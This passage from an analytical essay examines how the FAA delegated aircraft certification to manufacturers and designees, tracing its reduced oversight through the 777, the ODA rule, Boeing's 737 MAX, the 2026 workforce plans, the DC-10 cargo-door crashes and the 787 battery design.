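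The FAA said it spent more than 100,000 hours on the 777, more than on any earlier project. Its engineers therefore had more contact with the aircraft than the share of work it delegated suggests, which is evidence against a simple version of the loop. Over a five-year programme, though, that equals about ten people working full time.

They used the time mainly for spot checks. An FAA avionics specialist told McDermott that he couldn't possibly read all the test results in his area, and that "the ones that pass we don't even look at". European authorities were certifying the 777 at the same time. One of their officials complained that when FAA engineers were asked for information, they had said they did not know what was going on because Boeing employees were taking care of it. In response, an FAA official wrote a memo telling the engineers to find the answer and call back next time.

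The FAA began leaving test data in the manufacturers' files because it ran out of filing space. A federal property agency had limited offices' filing space in proportion to their staff, so the FAA required the manufacturers to store the records. This made the FAA more dependent on them, although no one had set out to reduce what it knew.

### Why the designs were still safe

GAO did not find that aircraft had become more dangerous as the FAA's expertise declined. Between 1983 and 1992, 173 accidents damaged an airliner beyond economic repair, and investigators had officially identified the causes of 122. A failure of the aircraft's design, systems or structure caused 16 of those, about 13 percent, while flight crew errors caused 84. The 757, the MD-11 and the 747-400, whose certification was heavily delegated, had no such accidents.

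These figures probably understate the role of design somewhat, because a confusing design can lead a crew into error. The 747-400 and MD-11 had also been in service for only a few years. Even so, the figures are good evidence that the manufacturers were competent. Mead gave them and their designees most of the credit, and said it was unclear how much FAA staff added.

This is compatible with the loop, which concerns the FAA's ability to check the work. As long as a manufacturer does good work, the accident record is the same whether the FAA checks it well or poorly. The difference appears only when the manufacturer makes a serious mistake, and airliner crashes are too rare for a decade of statistics to reveal much about how good the checks are.

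Mead did offer one example, a Boeing 767 crash that killed 223 people in Thailand in May 1991. A thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, had deployed in flight. Thai investigators concluded that no flight or wind tunnel tests had verified the designers' assumptions about a deployment at high speed. The American representative on the investigation told GAO he believed the FAA had added little value in this case. But the FAA certified the 767 in 1982, so the later growth in delegation cannot be to blame. The case better fits the committee's 1980 account, in which FAA staff were already too far behind to challenge the important assumptions.

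### The FAA's engineers in 2026

Similar complaints followed the 737 MAX crashes. An international review in 2019 found that some FAA engineers overseeing Boeing had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft, The Air Current reported. A later Senate committee report found that the FAA was often understaffed and sometimes unable to certify complex systems, according to AirInsight's *Whistleblower report critical of FAA oversight on Boeing*.

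The agency now has many more engineers than it did in 1980. It had 728 aviation safety engineers in fiscal year 2025 and expects to have 810 by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. The 1980 committee counted 318 aerospace engineers, though the job categories may not match exactly. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026) shows that the agency hired 60 engineers in 2025 and planned to hire 90 in 2026. Over ten years it expects to hire an average of 75 a year and lose 66, so most new hires will replace people who leave.

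The FAA estimates its staffing needs by multiplying the average time staff spend on each kind of task by the number of tasks it expects. This is a reasonable way to plan for growth in the industry, but it assumes the current division of labour, so it cannot show how many engineers the FAA would need to take work back from designees.

There is no up-to-date equivalent of the 1992 ratio of 11 designees per engineer. At the end of 2025 the FAA's certification service had 1,889 designees and 63 organisations with delegated authority. The plan does not give the number of employees who perform delegated work inside those organisations.

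Staff experience is also hard to judge from the published figures. Staff in the FAA's safety office were 46 on average when they joined and are 54 now, and safety-critical staff who retired in the last two fiscal years were 66 on average. These averages include inspectors, who check airlines and factories. Many recruits probably bring long experience from elsewhere, and the agency then gives them between one and 15 weeks of initial technical training. If much of that experience comes from industry, the FAA depends on the firms it regulates for new experts as well as for designees.

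The FAA also competes with those firms for staff. The plan lists payments of $10,000 to $25,000 for some new inspectors, but none specifically for engineers. Pay depends partly on how Congress funds the agency.

Federal job cuts probably did less damage to the FAA's engineering staff than headlines suggested. In May 2025, *The Trump administration is staffing up parts of FAA* (Katz, 2025) reported that more than 2,700 FAA employees wanted to take an incentive to leave. But the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026 2028* states that safety-critical staff were not eligible for the deferred resignation programme, and the safety office counts its engineers as safety-critical. The shortage of inspectors is better documented. In March 2026, the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general told Congress that this shortage made it difficult for the FAA to complete required inspections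 and retain institutional knowledge, according to *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

A larger staff may still lack the right skills, and the FAA has not measured its employees' skills well. FLYING's *GAO Questions the FAA Office of Aviation Safety's Workforce Oversight* reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found the safety office had no recurring, comprehensive review of its training curricula and no recurring assessment of its inspectors' and engineers' competencies. In June 2026, GAO told the Transportation Secretary in *Priority Open Recommendations* that the department still had not consistently assessed and addressed skills gaps in mission-critical jobs.

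The department's inspector general published an audit of the FAA's workforce plans in September 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (2026), a critical blog post, the plans contain nothing on skills gaps or on how long senior posts stay empty. A reader of the plans therefore could not discover a vacancy like the one the 1980 committee found when it looked into a regional office and learned that it had no chief engineer. The auditors also found that the FAA could not explain how it manages conflicts of interest when inspectors train with companies they regulate.

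Electric aircraft are the clearest current example of missing expertise. In a May 2026 report, GAO recorded stakeholders' complaints that too few FAA staff understood electric propulsion. The FAA replied that it had hired propulsion engineers and moved experienced people to emerging technologies as needed. According to the trade publication AIN (2026), the FAA's certification branches were eight full-time specialists short in July 2025, but officials said the gap was not affecting progress by March 2026. Legis1 notes that GAO did not independently verify this. The FAA has been evaluating applications since 2018 and has 23 projects, but it has not yet issued a type certificate for a crewed electric aircraft.

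Under the loop, an agency short of specialists would delegate more, as the FAA did with the 747-400. But AVweb's *GAO Flags Electric Aircraft Hurdles* reported that electric aircraft manufacturers complained of both limited FAA expertise and too little delegation. The FAA seems to have kept work that it was slow to do. It may be more cautious about delegating since the 737 MAX, and new firms may have few engineers with the certification experience that a designee needs. A regulator that lacks expertise can still refuse to delegate, but certification then takes longer.

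Slow certification is politically unpopular. In October 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for faster certification, citing long approval times and foreign competition (Ryan 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). The FAA would need years to train or recruit enough specialists to do the work faster itself, but it could delegate more of it almost immediately.

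## How authority moved from individual engineers to companies

In May 2004 the FAA had 2,725 designated engineering representatives (DERs), according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004). Only six companies held the Delegation Option Authorization, the older scheme for makers of small aircraft. The FAA wanted to rely less on individuals and more on companies.

In October 2005, the FAA published the rule that created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a company use its own employees to perform certification tasks for the agency. The FAA judges each designated engineering representative (DER) individually and then relies on that engineer's signature. Under an ODA, it judges the company's procedures and relies on the company to choose and supervise the engineers.

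### Why the FAA wanted the change

Authority moved to companies mainly because of workload. The FAA wrote that the industry's needs were growing faster than the agency's resources and that its certification work had increased fivefold in 50 years. It took the fivefold figure from GAO's 1993 report, though the figure may have originated with Boeing.

The FAA also wanted a single set of procedures. It was managing 189 company authorizations under four older schemes.

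The FAA hoped to save staff time by overseeing systems instead of people. Its staff would check that a company had sound procedures and followed them, and would spend less time supervising individual engineers. The agency described this as moving its focus "from reviewing test results to overseeing the designation program". It argued that safety would improve because staff could oversee more activity and concentrate on critical work.

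The FAA wrote that its "dependence on designees" had increased. It seems to have meant only that it used designees more, since it did not discuss whether its own staff could still do or judge the work.

The rule also let the FAA delegate any function that the statute allowed, and a company no longer needed to hold an FAA certificate first. One commenter wanted a list of governmental functions that the FAA could never delegate. The FAA refused, and it also removed its own proposed list of functions that it could delegate. It put such details into internal orders, which it can change without a new rule. This is convenient because the FAA cannot foresee every task, but the regulation itself sets almost no limits on delegation beyond those in the statute.

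### Supporters and opponents

Of the 36 people and organisations that commented, 11 generally supported the rule and 14 opposed it. Supporters included Gulfstream and two manufacturers' trade associations. Opponents included two unions whose members included FAA staff, and United Airlines, which objected to having to reapply for powers it already had.

Industry had helped to design the rule. General Electric's engine division was on the advisory committee that had recommended it and was pleased that the FAA had kept the spirit of the recommendations. The FAA considered no alternatives because it had developed the proposal with that committee. The companies that would use the scheme were unlikely to suggest hiring more FAA engineers instead, although it was sensible to consult them.

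Several opponents did suggest something like that. Others pointed to past problems with designees. One predicted that overseeing systems would make the FAA's oversight less specific and less technical, and that safety would eventually suffer. The FAA replied that it was already using a systems approach successfully with companies under the older schemes.

Little evidence supported that reply. In 2002 the FAA had adopted a policy of carrying out technical evaluations of 49 of those companies, to check whether the data they approved were sound. GAO found that the FAA had completed ten of them by June 2004. The FAA said it was giving companies time to work under their new procedures before carrying out these evaluations, and that meanwhile it evaluated them every two years under another programme. That programme checked whether they followed the regulations and their own procedures.

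Boeing, Piper and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) made the opposite complaint, that if the FAA was going to oversee systems, it should stop reviewing individual engineers. The FAA promised to reduce these reviews as each company showed that it could choose qualified people, and expected that some experienced companies might eventually choose them without any review.

The FAA also stated that the programme "does not introduce any type of self-certification". This is legally right, because the company acts for the FAA, the safety requirements stay the same, and a company that loses its authority cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. In ordinary speech, though, "self-certification" is a fair description of a company's employees finding that its designs comply. Company DERs had been doing that for decades, so the FAA was also right that ODA did not introduce it.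 ODA did give companies a new power to decide which employees would do it.

### The parts of an ODA

The company is the *ODA holder*. Its *ODA unit* is a group of at least two people who do the delegated work. The *ODA unit members* must include at least one administrator, along with engineers, test pilots, inspectors or other specialists, depending on the unit's functions. Before issuing the final rule, the FAA revised its definition of the unit to avoid suggesting that the members were themselves designees. The company is the designee, and the FAA does not consider itself to have appointed the members.

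Everything the unit does has to be in its *procedures manual*, which the FAA must approve before it grants an ODA. The manual lists the authorised functions and their limits, the procedure for each, the experience each position requires, and the training for members. It also explains how the company will audit the unit and correct any faults. The company can make minor changes to the manual on its own if the manual specifies which kinds.

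The FAA office that manages the ODA can inspect the company's premises and records at any time. In 2005 the FAA planned a formal evaluation every two years. The company has 48 hours to report any change that could affect its ability to meet the requirements.

Suppose a company with an ODA wants to install a new entertainment system in an existing airliner. It needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing design, and the FAA can authorise an ODA unit to issue one. The company first checks whether its manual covers this kind of modification, and if not, it must ask the FAA to extend its authority. The FAA then makes any findings it has reserved for itself, and the unit may not issue the certificate until those are complete.

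The company's design engineers produce the drawings, electrical analyses and test results that show compliance. A unit member with the right expertise reviews them and decides whether the modification complies. If it does, the unit issues the certificate. The company must keep the data and a record of the member's decision for as long as it has the ODA. FAA engineers can read this file at any time, but the aircraft may carry passengers before any of them has seen it.

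If an airline later reports smoke from the system, the company must investigate, and it must notify the FAA of any condition that could be unsafe. The unit decides only whether the proposed repair complies. For a new airliner, the FAA issues the type certificate itself, though unit members may have made most of the findings that support it.

In 1998 Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia after an electrical fire, killing 229 people. Canadian investigators suspected that the aircraft's entertainment system had contributed to the fire. A company with authority under one of the older schemes had approved the system's installation. The investigators concluded that the FAA's scheme had not ensured that the company's staff knew the aircraft well enough to judge how the system would interact with the aircraft's power supply. GAO reported that the FAA reviewed its oversight of the company and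 found that it had followed its policy, though parts of the policy were unclear. A wider FAA study in 2000 found a general lack of supervision of such companies, and the agency revised its policy in 2002.

The crash shows that FAA staff can follow the policy for overseeing systems and still miss an engineering mistake if the policy does not require anyone at the agency to look at the engineering.

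### DERs and ODA unit members compared

The table compares a DER employed by a manufacturer with an engineer in a manufacturer's ODA unit, under the 2005 rule.

| | Company DER | ODA unit member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the engineer | The company proposes; the FAA decides | The company; the FAA reviews its choices until it trusts the company to make them |
| Who supervises | An FAA engineer | The company, which the FAA oversees |
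| To whom the engineer reports | The FAA on delegated work; company managers on everything else | The management of the company's ODA |
| What the FAA sees | A signed form for each approval, and the supporting data if it asks | The company's procedures, audits and records when it inspects them |
| How the FAA withdraws authority | It ends the engineer's appointment | It limits, suspends or ends the company's authorization |

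PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, the three unions that represent the FAA's certification staff, described the change in their *Aircraft Certification "Transformation" Pre-Decisional Involvement Report* (2017). They wrote that DERs had been the FAA's "eyes and ears" and had told it directly about safety and compliance problems, whereas the ODA process discouraged unit members from contacting the agency. They also reported that some recent appointees did not understand the regulations or their history well, and that unit members had refused to answer the FAA's questions about compliance in several meetings attended by ODA managers.

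The unions attributed these refusals to fear of retaliation. That may be right, but a company might also want to settle its position before anyone speaks for it. Either way, the FAA engineer in the meeting does not hear the opinion of the person who reviewed the data.

An FAA office can dismiss one DER without much effect on a project, but suspending a large manufacturer's ODA would stop all of the company's delegated work at once. The FAA would probably have to do much of that work itself or leave it undone, so it is hard for the agency to threaten suspension credibly. It can restrict part of an ODA instead, and in 2005 it mentioned this as a possible response to a company that neglected safety problems in service.

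The FAA had also been slow to dismiss DERs. One FAA engineer told GAO that removing a DER who made incorrect approvals had taken two to three years. Some field offices preferred to let a designee's appointment expire to avoid an appeal. Over five years, the certification service dismissed 15 designees for lack of care or judgement and declined to renew 121.

An ODA may also protect engineers in a way the DER system did not. The company must ensure that neither other duties nor interference affects the unit's work, and the unit has its own managers and written procedures. A lone DER in a design department might find it harder to resist pressure from a programme manager. How well this protection works depends on whether the unit's managers support the engineer.

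### Boeing's ODA

Boeing's is the best-documented ODA. Its unit had about 1,500 members, long called authorized representatives, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. The FAA office that oversaw them, in Seattle, was the agency's largest ODA oversight office. The committee gave two counts of its staff:

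- In October 2019 an international panel that the FAA had commissioned counted 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six of those were senior engineers.
- In June 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers who did both certification and oversight, and three inspectors who did oversight.

By either count, Boeing had more than 60 unit members for each of these FAA engineers. GAO had found an average of about six designees per FAA employee in the certification service in 2004, and several engineers there said they would have too little time to monitor the work of more than ten.

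These ratios are not strictly comparable, because an ODA is supposed to need fewer overseers when the company supervises its own people. But the FAA's engineers in Seattle also had to do the certification work that the agency had kept for itself. The international panel thought there might be too few of them for both jobs, and that they might lack the experience to do the certification work.

During much of the 737 MAX's development, the unit's lead administrator was also the Boeing vice president in charge of safety, security and compliance for commercial aircraft. An executive of that rank can protect engineers from other managers, but also shares responsibility for the company's success.

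By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, mostly for failing to correct known problems or reporting them late. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the investigations found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented Boeing instead. Boeing settled the cases in December 2015, paid $12 million, and agreed that the top two leaders of its ODA unit "will not advocate" for the company. The FAA had prohibited interference with the unit's work since 2005, but apparently considered a separate ban on advocacy by its leaders necessary.

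### Pressure from Congress

Congress was encouraging company-level approval before the ODA rule. A 2003 law told the FAA to plan a system of certified design organisations, companies that would approve designs under their own certificates instead of a delegation. The FAA would have had to follow a more formal process to revoke such a certificate than to withdraw a delegation. When it issued the ODA rule, the agency cited the 2003 law as a sign of congressional support for overseeing systems.

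The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the agency to assess its certification process in consultation with industry. The FAA set up a committee to do this. Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA's transport aircraft directorate, co-chaired it with a Boeing employee who advised the administrators of the company's ODA. The committee recommended delegating more work on noise, emissions and maintenance instructions. Boeing and the AIA had asked in 2005 for more delegation on noise and emissions, and the FAA had replied that it did not expect to expand it.

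PASS, NATCA and AFSCME complained that Bahrami was the committee's only FAA member and that the committee included none of the technical specialists who oversaw certification. He left the FAA for a senior post at the AIA in 2013, and by 2020 he was back as the agency's head of aviation safety. These moves alone do not establish regulatory capture.

The 2012 Act therefore worked indirectly. Congress ordered a review, a committee with heavy industry involvement recommended more delegation, and the FAA made an expanded ODA programme part of a reorganisation of its certification service. When the unions asked why the service needed to change, managers cited Congress, industry complaints about delays, and a lack of resources.

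The FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018 more directly required the FAA to delegate fully each function in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. The FAA had insisted in 2005 that even a qualified company was not entitled to an authorization, but under the Act it needed a reason to take back a function it had approved. The Act also created a panel of experts to review the existing ODAs and an office to make ODA decisions more consistent. The FAA opened the office in March 2019, the month of the second 737 MAX crash. Congress changed the rules again in 2020.

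### What the FAA checked

GAO's 2004 review covered about 13,600 designees of all kinds, including doctors and flight examiners. Designees did more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification work, but the FAA had evaluated only six of its 18 designee programmes in seven years. Several engineers said accident investigations and safety orders came first, writing policy and regulations second, and overseeing designees third. Staff estimated they spent 5 to 15 percent of their time on this oversight.

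GAO did not find systematic safety problems as a result, which is some evidence that the designees were doing good work. It also found that the certification service's database did not record the number or kind of approvals each designee made, so the FAA could not easily direct its limited attention to the busiest designees or the most difficult approvals.

The FAA needed better information of this kind under the ODA programme, because it was going to watch individual engineers less. The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the programme in June 2011. In a summary of the department's main problems that November, the office reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their new enforcement role, and that some FAA offices had not tracked or dealt with poorly performing ODA staff. It also said that ODA had greatly reduced the FAA's part in approving the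 people who did the work.

The US Transportation Department Inspector General's October 2015 audit found that the FAA still had no comprehensive way to decide how many staff it needed to oversee companies with Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). FAA engineers and inspectors lacked the guidance, tools and data to concentrate on the greatest risks. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's summary of the audit, the problems these staff identified were often paperwork errors rather than faults that could cause the loss of a critical system.

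This is a serious criticism, since a focus on risk was one of the main arguments for ODA. It is also unsurprising, because an inspector needs more time and expertise to judge whether the analysis in a file is right than to compare the file with a manual.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about *undue pressure*, meaning interference by an employer with the judgement of staff who are acting for the authority. Thirty-nine percent said they had experienced it. A figure that high is hard to attribute to a few unhappy employees, and the FAA relied on these people's independence. The figure does not show how severe the pressure was or how often they gave in to it, and some may have been describing ordinary arguments about deadlines.

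### Whether delegation freed staff for critical work

The FAA's best argument for ODA is that its engineers should not spend their time on routine approvals. Most experts GAO consulted in 2004 agreed that designees let the agency concentrate on other areas of safety. Boeing told GAO that designees shortened certification and made better use of its staff. US airlines also had an excellent safety record in ODA's first decade, with one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

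By 2017 the FAA had little routine work left to delegate. PASS, NATCA and AFSCME cited an FAA scorecard showing that the agency delegated more than 99 percent of compliance findings to ODAs. The inspector general later reported that about 94 percent of certification activities at four manufacturers were delegated in 2018. Both figures count easy and difficult items equally, so the small share the FAA kept could still include most of the important decisions.

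The unions wrote their report to oppose the next step. As they understood the plan, the FAA would cut direct involvement in certification from about 40 percent of its certification service's resources to 15 percent, and put more into setting requirements early and auditing companies afterwards. They thought audits months or years after a finding would probably miss a bad design, and that a manufacturer might have delivered many aircraft by then. They also asked how engineers would learn to audit certification work if they no longer did any.

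The FAA's managers had cited a growing workload, but the unions replied that the number of certification projects had been stable for about a decade and that forecasts of growth relied on the industry's marketing projections. They added that the service had gained employees overall, but managers had not used the posts to increase the certification staff. The number of projects is a crude measure of workload, because one new airliner takes far more work than a small modification. The unions also had jobs to protect. Still, their account suggests that the shortage of certification engineers was partly the FAA's own choice.

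Managers said the unions' description did not fully capture the plan, and that they agreed with the unions about directing staff to the areas of greatest risk. The two sides disagreed over whether the FAA could identify those areas without taking part in the work. The unions gave examples of dangerous faults that FAA engineers had found in features many people would consider routine.

Boeing saved weight on the 787 by moving the fuel pump inlets in the centre tank upwards and towards the rear. That tank feeds both engines during take-off. Water in fuel sinks to the lowest part of a tank, and FAA engineers realised that when the aircraft raised its nose to take off, the water would run back to the pumps and could stop both engines. Boeing then staggered the inlets so that the crew would discover any water while still on the ground.

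## Two failures before the 737 MAX: the DC-10 cargo door and the 787 battery

The FAA's engineers caught the 787's fuel-pump problem but missed a fault in the aircraft's batteries, and in January 2013 the agency had to ground the American 787 fleet. It had earlier made a different kind of mistake with the DC-10, McDonnell Douglas's three-engined airliner. The FAA knew by 1972 that the rear cargo door could come open in flight, but it let the manufacturer organise the repairs without a binding order. In March 1974 a DC-10 lost that door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

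### How the door could look locked

Many aircraft doors open inwards, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo door opened outwards, so it depended on its latches.

A ground handler closed the DC-10's cargo door in two steps. First, an electric motor drove four hooks around rollers on the door sill. The hooks had to travel slightly past a balance point, or "over-centre", so that pressure on the door could not drive them back. If they stopped short, the pressure pushed back through the linkage towards the motor, and two bolts took the load.

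The handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch, closed a small vent in the door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, they blocked the pins, which should have jammed the handle and left the vent open. An aircraft with an open vent cannot build up enough pressure to blow out the door.

The handle, the vent and the cockpit light all depended on one linkage that could bend, so one hard push could defeat all three safeguards. The NTSB's *Explosive decompression, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) describes tests in which a force of about 120 pounds stowed the handle and closed the vent with the pins still out. The same force bent a tube until it touched the switch for the light, which needed less than an eighth of an inch of movement.

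Losing the rear cargo door was dangerous mainly because the sudden loss of pressure could break the cabin floor, and the cables that controlled the tail surfaces and tail engine ran through the floor's beams. The hold and the cabin above it are both pressurised, so the floor normally carries only people, seats and fittings. If the hold suddenly loses its air, the cabin air pushes the floor down. McDonnell Douglas estimated that a partly latched door could fail at a pressure difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch, or about 650 pounds per square foot of floor. Other cargo compartments on the DC-10 had vents to the cabin to relieve this pressure, but the rear one had none.

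### The 1970 test and the Windsor accident

The DC-10's cargo door first failed in July 1970, when it blew off an airframe during a pressure test and the floor collapsed, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, published during the grounding that followed the 1979 Chicago crash, reported that FAA inspectors knew about the failure and that the agency ordered McDonnell Douglas to correct it. Two years after the test, the rear hold still had no vents to the cabin.

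On 12 June 1972, a handler in Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of American Airlines Flight 96, a DC-10. Low voltage had stopped the latch motor before the latches were fully closed. The door handle would not close normally, so he pushed it with his knee. The door's warning light in the cockpit stayed off, but the vent in the door had closed slightly crooked. The handler pointed this out to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure.

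At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the two bolts sheared and the door blew off. Part of the floor fell into the hold. The pilots lost the use of the rudder and the tail engine, and the elevators, which control the aircraft's pitch, became extremely sluggish. They landed at Detroit by varying the thrust of the other two engines. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries. The lounge above the collapsed floor had no passengers in it, which may have saved the aircraft by reducing the weight on the control cables.

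Three airlines had already told McDonnell Douglas that the latch motors were failing. On 30 May the company had recommended heavier wiring, citing flight delays. The change was optional, and American Airlines had not made it.

On 6 July, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require two changes. The first was a lock that made it physically impossible to close the handle and vent unless the pins were engaged. The second was vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that a sudden loss of pressure in the hold, whatever the cause, would not endanger the flight.

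FAA Administrator John Shaffer replied the next day that all operators were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the changes in two McDonnell Douglas service bulletins within 300 hours. He added that complete venting might not be feasible, but that the FAA would consider the recommendations in any further action.

### An agreement in place of a directive

An airworthiness directive is a binding FAA order to inspect or modify an aircraft. A service bulletin contains the manufacturer's recommendations, which an airline can usually postpone or ignore without breaking the law.

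After Windsor, FAA staff prepared an emergency directive on the door. McDonnell Douglas offered to run its own campaign to modify the fleet instead, and Shaffer accepted, in what Time called "a gentleman's agreement". The FAA later described this as unprecedented for such an urgent and serious safety problem. According to Design News, Shaffer settled the matter with the president of the company's Douglas division, and managers at the FAA regional office that had begun the directive then stopped pursuing it.

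The campaign rested on three bulletins:

- Bulletin 52-27, from May, recommended the heavier wiring.
- Bulletin A52-35, from 19 June, added a viewing port over one of the locking pins, and decals showing what a correctly placed pin looked like. The port was an inch wide and fogged easily. The door was about 15 feet above the ground, so a handler might need a ladder, and a torch at night.
- Bulletin 52-37, from 3 July, added a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle.

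Of the three modifications, the support plate came closest to the NTSB's first recommendation. But McDonnell Douglas gave alert status to the bulletin for the viewing port and not to the one for the plate, and Shaffer named only the wiring and viewing port bulletins in his letter. None of the modifications added vents to the floor.

Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, thought repairs of this kind were inadequate. Convair was a division of General Dynamics that supplied parts for the DC-10. About two weeks after Windsor, Applegate wrote to his manager that the door was becoming less safe and called McDonnell Douglas's changes "Bandaid fixes". He also argued that the floor would be dangerous even with a perfect door, because a bomb or a mid-air collision could also depressurise the hold. He expected DC-10s to crash over the following 20 years unless the design changed,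 and wanted Convair to raise the matter urgently with McDonnell Douglas.

Convair's management decided not to, reasoning that McDonnell Douglas must already know about the problems. The Applegate memorandum came to light in the lawsuits after the Paris crash and is now a standard example in engineering ethics. It would have given the FAA few new facts, because the agency knew about the 1970 test and the NTSB had warned it about the floor. But a written forecast of crashes from a supplier's senior engineer might have made the agreement harder to defend.

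### The crash near Paris

When McDonnell Douglas issued the bulletins, it was still building the aircraft that later crashed, so its own factory should have installed the support plate. The company's records listed the plate as installed, but investigators found no plate, only rough work on the lock tube where someone had started the modification.

On 3 March 1974 that aircraft, operating as Turkish Airlines Flight 981, stopped in Paris on its way to London and filled up partly because of a strike at British Airways. The handler who closed the rear door noticed nothing unusual. The locking pins and the warning switch were out of adjustment and a link was bent. Later tests showed that in this condition the vent could close without the force needed at Windsor. Nobody checked the pins through the viewing port. According to Design News, nobody had taught the handler what the port was for, and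 he could not read the languages on the decals beside it.

The door came off at about 11,000 feet. This time passengers were seated above the hold. The floor collapsed, six passengers fell from the aircraft still in their seats, and the cables to the tail broke. The aircraft hit the ground 77 seconds later.

The French commission of inquiry concluded that all these risks had been evident since Windsor and that "no efficacious corrective action had followed". It recommended that authorities issue a binding directive whenever safety could be at serious risk, whatever it cost.

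Four days after the crash, the FAA made the three bulletins compulsory. They had been voluntary for nearly 21 months. Airlines had to carry them out before their DC-10s flew again. *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), the amended text of the FAA's order, also required a trained person to check the pins before each flight until the airline had fitted a better warning system. By July 1974 airlines also had to rework the latching mechanism, a more thorough repair that had been available since McDonnell Douglas first issued a bulletin for it in October 1973, over four months before the crash.

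A second order, FAA directive 74-12-07 (1974), gave airlines until December to modify the vent doors, replace the viewing windows and change the markings. In 1975 the FAA finally required stronger or better-vented floors on all wide-body airliners, including the Boeing 747 and the Airbus A300. It later changed the design rules so that a new airliner must survive the sudden opening of a hole of up to 20 square feet, about the size of the DC-10's rear door.

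The FAA doubts that a directive in 1972 would have prevented the crash, because the records wrongly showed that the aircraft already had the plate. That is a reasonable doubt about a directive that only repeated the bulletins. But if the FAA had required floor vents, as the NTSB recommended, the aircraft might have survived even with a badly closed door. A missing vent would also have been easier to notice than a missing plate inside a door mechanism.

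The agency was slow to apply the lesson to other aircraft. It did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until after February 1989, when a door opened on a United Airlines 747 and nine passengers died. A door on a Pan Am 747 had failed similarly in 1987, and the NTSB again criticised the manufacturer and the FAA for not acting in time.

### Who decided what on the DC-10

It is unclear what role designees played in approving the original door. Neither the NTSB, in its Windsor report, nor the FAA, in its account of the Paris crash, discusses who approved the design for the government, and the FAA does not say who signed the false record of the support plate. By 1980 the FAA was reserving the review of failure analyses for its own staff, but this does not establish who had reviewed the door's failure analysis a decade earlier.

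The FAA Administrator himself decided to drop the directive, using a power the agency had not delegated. The FAA also did not depend on McDonnell Douglas to understand the danger, since its own staff had already drafted an order.

The head of the FAA set aside his staff's order at McDonnell Douglas's request, which looks more like capture than anything else in the case. The company was competing with Boeing and Lockheed for a market that many people thought too small for three wide-body aircraft, and a public emergency order could have reduced its sales. But the FAA head may have believed that a cooperative manufacturer would do the work just as quickly, and one decision does not establish how the agency generally acted. In 1979 Daugherty, an FAA official, told Time that the agency was "not playing footsie with the industry", but he conceded that members of Congress prodded senior officials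 to approve aircraft faster and that company engineers tried to impress FAA examiners to speed up projects.

### New rules for the 787's batteries

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it wanted to use rechargeable lithium-ion batteries on the 787. No large airliner had yet had them permanently installed. Each 787 has two of the same model. The main one powers some electronic equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Each weighs about 62 pounds and has eight cells containing a flammable liquid.

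Inside a cell, a thin plastic separator keeps two long strips of metal foil apart. If something pierces the separator, current flows directly between the strips (an internal short circuit) and heats the cell. Above a certain temperature, the materials in the cell react and give off heat, which makes them react faster. During this process, called thermal runaway, the cell vents smoke and liquid, and it may heat neighbouring cells until they do the same.

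The existing rules for aircraft batteries did not cover several ways lithium-ion batteries can fail. The FAA therefore wrote special conditions, which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. Its staff developed them with Boeing's participation, published a draft in April 2007 and adopted nine requirements that September. One required the cells to stay at safe temperatures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and another required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

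That describes thermal runaway, so the FAA had foreseen the hazard and banned it. But Boeing still had to show that the battery complied. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the FAA approved a version of Boeing's compliance plan in January 2007, before it had published even the draft conditions.

### An assumption based on one test

Boeing had contracted the power system to Thales of France, which contracted the battery to GS Yuasa of Japan. In its 2009 safety assessment, Boeing classified a battery fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire and required protections that would make overcharging a one-in-a-billion event. It expected an internal short circuit to do no more than make one cell vent smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could handle.

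The main evidence for this was a test by GS Yuasa in November 2006. Its engineers drove a steel nail into one cell of a charged battery to short-circuit it. The cell vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not vent. This was a development test on a pre-production battery, at the temperature of a typical flight. The battery's metal case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft.

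Two earlier laboratory incidents had also shown that the battery could fail. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire while a supplier was charging it, and investigators suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging. In July 2009 a cell vented during a test of the whole electrical system, probably because of an internal short circuit after repeated misuse. The companies redesigned parts of the battery and its charging protection after each event, and the FAA knew about both. The other cells did not vent in the 2009 test, which may have strengthened Boeing's confidence that runaway would not spread. The NTSB thought the result did not justify more confidence, because nobody had designed the test to find out whether runaway would spread.

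### Prediction and experience

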